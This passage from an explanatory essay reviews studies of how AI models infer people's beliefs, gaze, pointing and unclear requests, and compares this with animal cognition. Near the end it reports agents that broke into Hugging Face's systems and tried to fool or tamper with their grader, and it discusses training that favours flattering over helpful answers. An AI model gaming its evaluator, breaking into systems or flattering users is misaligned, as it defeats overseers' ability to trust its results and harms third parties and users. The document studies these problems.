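Researchers can run a more direct test when the opponent is a program whose beliefs they can read. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. At each point, the opponent had a definite estimate of where GPT-5.4 would go next. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 this estimate, it made the best choice in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67% without it.

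When GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's estimate from past moves, its answers were less accurate than if it had answered "50%" every time. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before predicting the next move made no reliable difference to its predictions. GPT-5.4 used a belief well once it had one but had trouble inferring it from behaviour, which is nearly the reverse of Llama-3.1-8B's problem. The stories Llama read make the belief easy to infer, whereas in the game the only evidence is a series of moves. Xie and colleagues used few matches for some of these comparisons. Their opponents also followed mathematical rules, so a model's knowledge of how people usually behave may not have helped much.

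### Choosing the same word

Cooperation is a different problem because both players want to be predictable. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players, each with a profession, have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a baker and a farmer might be given "oven", "tractor", "wheat" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "wheat" is the obvious choice because it suits both.

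If only the baker knows both professions, the farmer has no reason to think of baking, so the baker should choose "tractor" and the farmer should expect that. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either profession. Two players choosing at random would agree on the right word about 6% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the 14 models tested, succeeded almost every time when both players knew the professions and when only one did. When neither knew, it struggled unless prompted to consider its partner's knowledge. Most of the other models, which were smaller, succeeded only 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. The better-informed player tended to choose the word for its own profession or the shared word, although its partner could not anticipate either. When neither player knew the other's profession,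 nearly all failures involved a player choosing the word for its own.

The small models often treated what they knew as something both players knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success is harder to interpret because it also wrote the ten scenarios, which may have suited its own associations. Each model also seems to have played with a copy of itself, so two players with the same habits could agree without either having an accurate model of the other. Relying on shared habits would work less well with a partner who is different, as would the chimpanzee's method of judging by her own strength.

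### Seeing what someone sees

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, tested 37 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on two tasks. In one, the models answered questions about people's intentions in ambiguous everyday scenes. All of them did better than chance, and GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, came close to human accuracy. In the other, a doll faced a group of cans, and the models had to choose how the cans looked from the doll's position. All of them scored below the 29% expected from guessing.

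Young children who take a similar test tend to choose the view from where they are sitting, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the models made the same egocentric error. The below-chance scores suggest that something drew the models towards wrong answers, but not what it was. Larger models were better at recognising intentions but no better at taking the doll's perspective, so the team suggested that perspective-taking might need a different kind of architecture. The evidence for this is weak, because the two tests differed in many other ways. The everyday scenes probably resembled photographs in the training data, where the surroundings often reveal what people are doing, while the arrangements of cans did not. The models are also now two years old.

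In a more recent study of gaze, *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a man at a table looking at one of several objects, and asked models which object he was looking at. A revised version includes GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025. The table shows how often people and models were right when the man could turn his head freely. The people saw a separate set of photographs of about the same difficulty.

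| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4o, although it is much more capable in general. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues changed one cue at a time, much as comparative psychologists do with animals. The man kept his head still, facing one object, and moved only his eyes to look at the others. GPT-5.2's answers hardly depended on his eyes, and with three or four objects on the table, it chose the object his head was facing more often than the one he was looking at.

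The team ruled out several other explanations. Models could find the named objects in the photographs, and sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. But the team prompted the models to answer without explaining their reasoning, and all the photographs in the main study show the same man. The leading models of late 2026 might do better.

### Pointing and speaking

People who want to show something to a machine usually point and talk at the same time. In *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 15,000 images of a pointing hand from the viewpoint of the person pointing, as a camera in smart glasses would record it. Some are real photographs and others are synthetic or edited. The accompanying words, such as "this object", often don't identify the target because most of the images contain at least two objects of the same kind.

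On the real photographs, the best existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, marked the right object 70% of the time, compared with 92% for people. When asked a question about the object, the best model scored 54% and people 88%. Accuracy at marking the object rose to 82% with a method that worked out the direction of the finger, listed the objects along that line, and then checked them against the words. The models were all fairly small ones that anyone can download, so the leading commercial models may be closer to human scores.

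Even following the finger exactly would not always lead to the right object. Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) note in *CAPE* that the target usually lies on the line from the person's head through the fingertip, but sometimes lies closer to the one from the wrist through the fingertip. Herbort and Kunde found a similar disagreement between people who point and people who watch them. The head can also mislead, for example when someone points at a cup while looking at the robot that is supposed to fetch it.

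Eyiokur and colleagues trained a separate network on each line and added a step to choose between the two networks' answers. This improved on earlier systems by about four points on a standard benchmark. A single network given both lines did worse than one given only the head line. Evidently, the network could use either line but did not learn when to rely on each.

Speech adds the problem of perspective, since "the box to my right" and "the box to your left" can be the same box. For *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) recorded nearly 14,000 instructions that people gave a robot through words, gestures and glances, indoors and outdoors. They found that existing models combined these signals poorly. Adding a component that preserves information from each signal improved one model, CLIP, by 3.4%. Because CLIP dates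 from 2021, these findings are good evidence that the signals are hard to combine, but weaker evidence that current systems can't combine them.

### Errors that newer models still make

The most common error in the text-based tests is to assume that other people have information that only the model has. Llama-3.1-8B predicted that characters would act on facts they didn't know, and small models in the word game expected their partners to guess a profession that nobody had told them. More capable models make this error less often. GPT-5 created false beliefs as reliably as it answered questions about them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually allowed for a partner who knew less. But Gemini still needed a prompt when neither player knew about the other. The prompts in these tests also tell the model that someone's knowledge matters, which real work requests seldom do.

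Greater general ability has not had the same effect on reading gaze, at least up to GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues think this is mainly due to the training data, because few photographs clearly show a person whose eyes and head point in different directions. They tested this by training GazeLLE further on some of their own photographs. When the head and eyes pointed at different objects, its accuracy rose from 16% (below chance) to 34% (slightly above chance). The test photographs showed the same people as the training photographs, so GazeLLE may partly have learned to read those particular faces. Even so, the improvement suggests that the bias isn't built into this kind of network.

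Such a bias may be hard to notice in ordinary use because people usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at. A model that judges gaze by head direction will therefore often be right, but it will make the same mistake whenever someone glances sideways.

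## When a request leaves things unsaid: how AI systems misread people

People rarely tell an assistant everything it needs to know. "Send the report to the team" doesn't specify which report, which team, or whether to use email or chat. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several different tasks, only one of which the person wants. Unlike a question about where Sally will look for her marble, it doesn't make clear that someone's state of mind matters, so an AI system has to notice that something is missing before it can work out what the person meant.

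### Three ways to get a request wrong

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, divide communication into four parts:

intended task → message → inferred task → action

A sender puts an intended task into words, and a receiver infers a task from those words and acts on it. An interpretation failure occurs when the inferred task differs from the intended one, and an execution failure occurs when the action doesn't achieve what the sender intended. If someone asks "Who designed this building?" and an AI system answers "an architect", that is an interpretation failure, because the person wanted a name. Naming the wrong architect would be an execution failure, because the system inferred the right task but did it badly.

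A system can also infer what a person wants but fail to act on it. For example, an agent might ask which folder a file belongs in, repeat the answer correctly, and then save the file in the default folder. Yang and colleagues' scheme would count this as an execution failure too, even though the agent had the information and skill it needed. Llama-3.1-8B made a similar error when it correctly stated what a character knew but didn't use this when predicting her behaviour. To identify this failure, we could ask the system to state the task and separately test whether it can do the task with complete instructions. If it passes both tests but still does something else, it probably isn't using what it inferred.

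Yang and colleagues measured how often five open-weight models misidentified a task. For each of 6,629 factual questions, the models chose between two descriptions of what was being asked for, or answered that neither fitted or the question was unclear. Error rates ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron. Most of Nemotron's extra errors occurred when the correct description came last in the list, so they may reflect how it handles multiple-choice questions more than how it understands requests.

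The models also answered the questions in separate runs. In 56% of cases, a model identified the task correctly but got the answer wrong. So with short, fairly clear questions like these, models fail far more often because they lack the knowledge to answer than because they misread the task.

### Asking or guessing

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a question lacks essential information. They wrote two versions of each of 142 factual questions. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of in one version, and only "Of which tribe was this chief?" in the other. Both versions had the same correct answer.

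Five open-weight models nearly always answered the complete questions. When a question was shortened so that it didn't say who or what it was about, they asked for clarification or refused 33.7% of the time, with each model between 32% and 36%, and answered the rest. The share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% for the complete questions they answered to 52.0% for the shortened ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it got only the complete version right 97 times and only the shortened version right 20 times.

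Nearly half the answers to the shortened questions were correct. Some of these questions still contained strong clues, and quiz questions tend to be about famous people and things, so guessing the best-known candidate may often work. More seriously, the models rarely indicated that they were guessing. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed. Wrong answers to the shortened questions contained words like "might" or "I think" about as often as wrong answers to the complete ones (27% and 22%).

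The test conditions may have encouraged guessing. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and either turned extended reasoning off or set it as low as possible. They also cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess because common evaluations sometimes award a point for a guess but never for a question.

Sadi and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so their study can't show that the models guess more than people would in the same situation. Someone asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" in conversation would almost certainly ask which chief. The same person might well guess in a written quiz, where they can't ask for clarification and a blank scores nothing.

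### The same wrong reading every time

Several tools for detecting unclear programming requests have a model write multiple programs for the same request and ask the user a question if the programs behave differently. These tools assume that the model's errors vary, as they would if it chose randomly between the possible meanings. If it always chose the same wrong meaning, running it again would not reveal the ambiguity.

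Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used 378 short Python tasks, each in its original wording and in three altered versions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. A model wrote ten programs for each version, which the researchers ran on the same inputs. If all ten behaved identically, the model had settled on one reading of the task.

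GPT-4.1-mini misread 11% of the original tasks, 23% of the ambiguous ones, 32% of the incomplete ones and 50% of the contradictory ones. Across all three models, the rate for the altered tasks ranged from 23% to 55%. The contradictory tasks are a somewhat unfair test, since no program can meet conflicting requirements, and the sensible response is to point out the conflict. Altering the wording made little difference on a set of competition problems whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which probably made up for some of what the wording left out.

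One of the original tasks, finding the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, was already ambiguous. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. Many human programmers would probably have made the same choice, so this looks like a bias towards the ordinary reading of the words. However, Richter and Papadakis did not measure whether the models usually prefer the most common reading, or compare them with human programmers.

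Settling on one reading can even be the best way to guess. Suppose that 70% of people who make this request want the largest number of any kind and 30% want the largest whole number. A system that always chooses the first reading will be right 70% of the time. A system that chooses the first reading 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But if the system always chooses the first reading, the 30% who mean the second will get the wrong program however often they repeat the request. To serve those people too, the system has to ask or state its assumption.

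### When an agent can ask

Mistakes matter more when an AI agent works alone for a long time, because it may build many later steps on a wrong guess. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed information about the goal, the rules to follow, the files or tools to use, or the background. They ran each task with and without letting the agent question a simulated user, a language model that knew what was missing.

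The 285 altered tasks involved using software tools, doing office work in a simulated company, and repairing code. The table shows three of the models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved when it could not ask | Solved when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
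| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Office work | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 34% | 40% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

The low success rates without questions partly reflect how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. Half of the software-tool tasks, for example, were ones that agents had failed in every trial without the missing information. The improvement from asking is more informative, though small differences may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question while repairing code, yet its score for partial progress was seven points higher when it was able to ask.

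The tendency to answer without asking varies by model and by task. GPT-5.2 asked questions in most attempts on all three kinds of task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked often about office work but rarely about code. Not asking isn't always a mistake. When none of the models could ask, Claude solved more of the code-repair tasks than the other two, perhaps because the code contained much of what the request left out.

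An AI judge looked for problems in the attempts that included questions. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts and too little clarification in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. Switching models can therefore change which problem is more common. The judge also found problems with how models integrated information in 7% to 15% of attempts, depending on the model. These may include cases where an agent got the answer it needed but didn't use it.

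The wording of a request also affected how agents handled missing details. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently made a wrong assumption. Deleting the detail entirely seemed to make the gap easier for them to notice. This is a problem because people who leave out a detail usually have it in mind, so they are likely to write "the file" rather than not mention a file at all.

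All the models in these experiments are older or less capable than the best ones available in late 2026, which may differ in how often they ask what a person means instead of guessing.

### How often users notice

It is hard to find out how often this happens in ordinary use. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the problems that people described in about 53,000 Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots between late 2022 and mid-2025. On average, 61.3% of the problems with each chatbot fell into a category called "Valid and Reliable". The category covers almost any failure to do the job properly, including made-up facts and inconsistent answers, so the figure doesn't show how often users felt misunderstood. The paper also cites earlier research in which ChatGPT users were often dissatisfied when the chatbot failed to grasp their intent.

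Complaints would be an imperfect measure even if researchers counted misunderstandings separately. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and nobody can report a misreading they haven't noticed. Someone who asks for a program to find the maximum value in a list may never check whether it handles decimals as they wanted.

Sadi and colleagues report that Watson and colleagues analysed about 370,000 real queries and found that underspecified ones were associated with more made-up answers. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial tests, although underspecified queries may also differ from others in difficulty.

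### What developers aim for

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It now organises the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. Under the new Spec, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but not the only one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand someone's intentions.

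*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's aim as grasping what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. OpenAI is also concerned about the opposite error, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In inverse-planning terms, a model that is too literal considers only the words of the request, while a presumptuous one gives too much weight to its own assumptions about what people usually want or ought to want.

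OpenAI gives the example of someone about to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can raise the possibility of regret and help the person think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the person has already made. Mowshowitz reports that the model should respond to ambiguous questions by covering the different possibilities where it can and asking for clarification as needed.

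Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. This matters for underspecified requests, where the hard part is often judging whether a gap is serious enough to justify interrupting someone. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what its models do.

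### What helps, and what it costs

Asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the question:

probability of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a mistake would waste an hour and a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If there is a 30% chance that the system has misread the request, guessing wastes 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 1%, guessing wastes about half a minute, so it should carry on. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a system should neither always ask nor never ask.

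Pu and colleagues found that an agent can ask fewer questions when it is told the user is busy. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make 300 attempts at software-tool tasks under each of several descriptions of the user. When they described the user as waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions, and asking raised its partial-progress score by 25.6 points. When they described the user as very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and gained 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the earlier improvement.

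The rule works only if the system can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be wrong. A system that considers only one reading will put that probability close to zero and won't ask. Richter and Papadakis saw this effect when they simulated a tool that asks a question whenever a model's ten programs disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, compared with 75.8% with the original wording.

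In 23% of the ambiguous tasks, all ten programs had the same wrong reading, so the tool never asked anything. When it did ask, it asked about the differences between the programs, which didn't help if they were all wrong in a more basic way. Writing more programs makes a second reading more likely to appear, but the cost rises quickly. Having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one program for each of the 378 tasks cost about $1.30, and having it write ten for each cost $13. Richter and Papadakis estimate that cutting the risk of missing a reading to below 1% would take 300 programs per task and cost over $391.

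Clarifying a request before sending it takes fewer resources. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite factual questions for other models, using their findings about which features of a message lead to misreadings. Errors in identifying the task fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, compared with 3.85% after a general rewrite. In 97% of the messages it changed, the rewriting model kept the question and just added a line stating what kind of answer to give.

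Wrong answers fell by only one percentage point, from 59.3% to 58.3%, because most of them did not come from misreading the question. The rewriting model also had access to the intended task. The method can therefore help people who know what they want but forgot to say part of it, but not a system that receives only the incomplete request.

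## Whether animal evidence carries over to machines

Animal studies could make us more or less confident that a machine can read people. The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Some animals respond correctly to some human intentions.
2. Their minds differ from ours.
3. Those tasks therefore do not require a human mind.
4. A machine could therefore do them too.

The claim that animals can respond correctly to human intentions is fairly secure for a few tasks, such as telling a teasing person from a clumsy one. It is less secure if responding correctly means understanding the person, because a simple rule about the person's behaviour can explain most of the results. The argument doesn't depend on understanding, though, because if a simple rule is enough for a task, the task requires even less humanlike cognition than we thought. We might then hesitate to call it inferring an intention.

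Animal minds also differ from ours in structure. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, birds have no neocortex, the part of the brain that mammals use for much of their problem-solving, and an octopus has a cluster of neurons in each arm. But dogs and apes, like us, have bodies and get hungry and frightened, and they share ancestors with us.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that goals come from this common ground. Living things have to stay alive, so evolution has given them ways to tell good from bad before a mistake kills them. Thirst makes an animal look for water, for example, and a bitter taste makes it spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Language models have no such needs, and Heylighen thinks their goals come from what users ask. A dog watching someone reach for a sausage may be able to draw on its own experience of wanting one, but a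 language model can't.

The animal evidence shows that some tasks don't require the uniquely human parts of our minds, but they might still require something that humans and dogs share. Similarly, cats and lizards show that walking doesn't require human legs, but they don't show that it can be done without legs. Studying more species won't settle whether needs and feelings matter, because every animal that researchers have tested has needs.

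Tests of machines can settle the question for particular tasks. GPT-5 does not feel hunger, but in the study by Sohail and colleagues it earned about as much as people in a game that rewards anticipating an opponent. This evidence from machines, not dogs, shows that the optimistic conclusion is true of some tasks.

Language models also have an enormous written record of what people want and do, which no animal has. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values from this record along with facts. For inverse planning, a model can learn from text how people with a given goal tend to behave, so it doesn't have to imagine what it would do itself. This could make up for a lack of shared experience, but only for things that people write about or photograph. GPT-5.2's trouble with sideways glances may reflect a gap in the record.

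### Success with familiar cues only

The pessimistic argument is that animals do well with familiar cues and badly with unfamiliar ones, so they must have learned the cues rather than the purposes behind them. On this view, AI systems will also fail when patterns change, because they too learn from patterns they have seen before.

Much of the evidence on dogs fits this description. For example, dogs avoid stealing food when they can see a person's eyes, but they didn't use their own experience of a hidden screen to judge what she could see. The apes that passed the goggles test are a possible exception. An animal can also fail an unfamiliar test for reasons unrelated to understanding. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools until researchers hung the tools up instead of laying them on the ground, according to Asterisk. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things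 up from a flat surface.

The inference from animals to machines is weaker still, because far more is familiar to a language model than to a dog. A dog may know a few dozen people well, but a model has learned from the writing of millions, so a situation that is new to the dog may be ordinary to the model.

Even so, models sometimes depend on familiar forms. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how Mitchell and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rewrote them with made-up alphabets that reordered some letters or replaced them with symbols. People did about as well as before, while several GPT models did much worse. Those models are now old, but Mitchell's group found a subtler problem in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and two of its rivals. When these models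 solved a visual puzzle correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The researchers had represented colours as numbers, and the models sometimes found patterns in the numbers themselves.

The pessimistic argument is therefore a good reason to test models in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't predict where they will fail. Models can even err in the opposite direction from animals. The dogs in Lonardo's experiments seemed to give a mistaken person's view too much weight, while Llama-3.1-8B gave it too little.

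### What breeding and training reward

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) compares the domestication of dogs to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that has already learned from text into an assistant. Early dogs became attentive, responsive and less threatening because people favoured dogs with these traits. Post-training similarly teaches a model when to help, push back or admit uncertainty. Wladawsky-Berger writes that this makes AI "livable" rather than smarter in a narrow technical sense.

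This fits the Siberian foxes quite well, since selection for tameness seems to have changed how they reacted to people more than what they could understand. But in foxes tameness comes first, making them calm enough to stay near people and learn about them, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows about people before post-training begins. So the main way tameness may have helped dogs and foxes read us has no clear equivalent in AI training.

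In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems with animals by who controls their reproduction. People decide which models to build and release, much as a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. By this standard, AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

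Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) define domestication differently. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, they argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control. National Geographic (2013) gives a disputed account in which wolves first approached people of their own accord. If that account is right, the earliest dogs had no breeder, whereas AI systems have had developers from the start.

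A puppy inherits its parents' genes but has to learn about people for itself, whereas a copy of a language model has everything the original learned. Training changes a model directly in response to examples, without the need for a useful mutation. Training therefore combines what breeding does to a population with what upbringing does to one animal, so the long dispute over which of these explains dogs' skill doesn't arise in the same form.

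### Understanding people or pleasing them

Neither breeders nor AI developers can reward understanding directly. They see behaviour, and they keep or reinforce the behaviour they like.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model of this kind of selection. In each generation, every copy of an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only one choice is rewarded in that generation, and only the copies that make it reproduce. Suppose completing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and following the rule in 20%. If every copy always completes the task, the population dies out the first time following the rule is rewarded. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule.

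Selection matches behaviour to the rewards, whatever they are. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can teach undesirable behaviour as effectively as a good one teaches desirable behaviour. They also show that later training that rewards only task performance can undo what an agent learned from people, although this takes longer if the earlier learning was extensive and the agent retains it. Their agents don't need to understand why people reward one choice or the other.

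Whether selection favours understanding can depend on what users know when they rate answers. Suppose one assistant works out what each user needs, and another says whatever will please them. They give the same answer in 90 out of 100 conversations, so those conversations give developers no reason to prefer either. In the other ten, users prefer the pleasing answer six times and the helpful one four times. Developers who go by users' ratings will choose the assistant that pleases, even though it understands less. If users could see the consequences of each answer before rating it, developers might well choose the helpful assistant instead.

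*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about alignment. It models alignment as a service to humans that reduces an AI system's ability to replicate. In this model, selection can favour alignment if people reward aligned systems in particular. If other systems get the same rewards, the aligned ones are at a disadvantage because they replicate less. Similarly, understanding what users intend gives a system no advantage if users reward a lucky guess or a flattering answer just as highly.

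A system can also learn to satisfy whoever is judging it without doing what the judge had in mind. Clever Hans did this when he watched his questioners' heads instead of working out sums. Brennan and colleagues describe a more serious case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks. About 700 of them later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way, so we can't say that training for approval caused it.

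Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry raise another objection to the comparison with dogs. They argue that animal breeders chose traits that left people in control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control (summarised in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). They add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare but catastrophic failures.

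Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This shows that selecting on behaviour can work, but it does little to answer the worry about rare failures. Misreading one command in ten thousand would be a very good record for a dog, but at that rate an assistant used by a billion people would make many thousands of mistakes a day. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs to fight.

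### Methods that carry over

The methods used to study dogs might apply to machines even if the findings don't. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that these methods can protect researchers from both underestimating and overestimating AI.

Their example of underestimating an animal is a test of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they couldn't track it mentally. It later turned out that the container had distracted the dogs, and they had followed it instead of the reward. Dogs did better in other tests.

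Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models' mistakes with large numbers. Models read text in chunks that can each contain several digits, and the usual way of splitting a number into chunks can make it hard to line up the digits for a sum. Grouping the digits from right to left greatly improves the models' arithmetic. Image recognition is an example of the opposite mistake. Some systems seemed to recognise objects as well as people do, but failed when researchers made changes to the pictures that were too small for a person to see. The systems had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

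Sunayana Rane and colleagues offer more detailed advice in *Position*, the paper that recommends the label "functional theory of mind". They set out five principles:

- Design controls as if trying to prove yourself wrong. Chimpanzees in one study chose the picture that matched a sample over 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular pictures.
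- Vary the materials. Pigeons memorised the answers in a matching task with 24 pictures, but learned the general rule when there were hundreds.
- Study the kinds of errors as well as the number.
- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the process that produces it.
- Give the animal or machine a fair chance to show what it can do.

Rane and colleagues applied these principles to GPT-4o to test whether it could infer that A is bigger than C from the statements that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o answered the simplest versions correctly every time. With longer lists, it scored 97% when the stated order matched the animals' real sizes, 92% when the items were meaningless strings of letters, and 78% when the stated order reversed the animals' real sizes. The last score suggests that GPT-4o's prior information about animals interfered with its use of the information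 in the prompt.

The hardest version came from animal research. GPT-4o saw pairs of words from a hidden sequence of seven, chose one word from each pair, and was told only whether it was correct. It learned the neighbouring pairs within three to five attempts, but scored only 40% when choosing between words it had not seen together, roughly what guessing would give. Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacked a general ability to make such inferences. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because this version also removed any mention of size, and GPT-4o may not have treated the words as ordered. Newer models may also do better. Still, the simplest test would have been misleading on its own, because GPT-4o scored 100% on it.

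### Judging a mind by human standards

Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina argue that terms like "theory of mind" and "understanding" can mislead us when we apply them to AI, because they encourage conclusions that hold only for human minds. Mitchell gives a similar warning about animals. When a monkey seems to be smiling in a photograph, we tend to think it is happy, but the expression is actually a sign of terror.

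The opposite mistake, often called anthropocentric bias, is to treat the human way of doing something as the only real way. Asterisk compares people who dismiss language models as "just" predicting the next word to the behaviourists, who explained animal behaviour without mentioning thoughts and mostly studied animals pressing levers. Their experiments were rigorous but gave animals little opportunity to do anything clever. Similarly, if a method tracks nested beliefs with a list and a simple program, its difference from human thinking is no reason to deny that it gets the beliefs right.

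The Clever Hans problem is also worse with machines in one respect. Developers have optimised language models to please us, as Asterisk notes, and the models are good at detecting what a user expects. A researcher who thinks a model is simple-minded may write prompts that bring out simple-minded answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding on the prompts in advance and having someone score the answers without knowing which condition they came from.

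### An unwilling–unable test for an assistant

Adapting the unwilling–unable test shows how these methods would work in practice. Suppose an AI assistant is preparing a report and needs a spreadsheet from its user's colleague, Dana. It can read a log of the upload. In every version of the log, she starts the upload twice, it stops at 90% both times, and the spreadsheet never arrives. The assistant can then offer her another way to send it, or ask whether she has any concerns about sharing it.

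It makes sense for an assistant to offer Dana another way to send the spreadsheet if she is trying to send it, and to ask about her concerns if she is holding it back. The simplest test would compare a dropped connection with a press of the "cancel" button, but an assistant could pass it by associating the word "cancel" with refusal. The test therefore needs cases of both endings when Dana is trying to send the spreadsheet and when she is holding it back.

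| How the upload ends | Dana is trying to send the file | Dana is holding it back |
|---|---|---|
| She presses "cancel" | The page has just swapped the "cancel" and "send" buttons | The buttons are in their usual places |
| The connection drops | The office network fails | The network is working, but she switches off her own connection and soon switches it back on |

All four logs should include references to both the buttons and the network, so that the assistant can't use either as a clue. None should contain words such as "sorry" or "refused", which would be the written equivalent of the "oops!" and "ha-ha!" in the early dog study. People sometimes cancel an upload because they chose the wrong file, so the researchers should first ask a group of people what Dana is trying to do and keep only the logs on which nearly everyone agrees. They should also write many versions with different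 people and objects, and give each one to the assistant in a new conversation.

The next table shows three possible results, with invented figures for how often the assistant offers Dana another way to send the file.

| Trying, "cancel" | Trying, connection | Holding back, "cancel" | Holding back, connection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 15% | 15% | It responds to what Dana is trying to do |
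| 15% | 90% | 15% | 90% | It responds to how the upload ended |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | It offers help whatever she does |

An assistant that always offers help would probably get good ratings in everyday use, because most people who fail to send a file do want to send it. But it would misread everyone who didn't want to share something and keep pressing them to share it. Training that rewards agreeable responses could easily produce this error.

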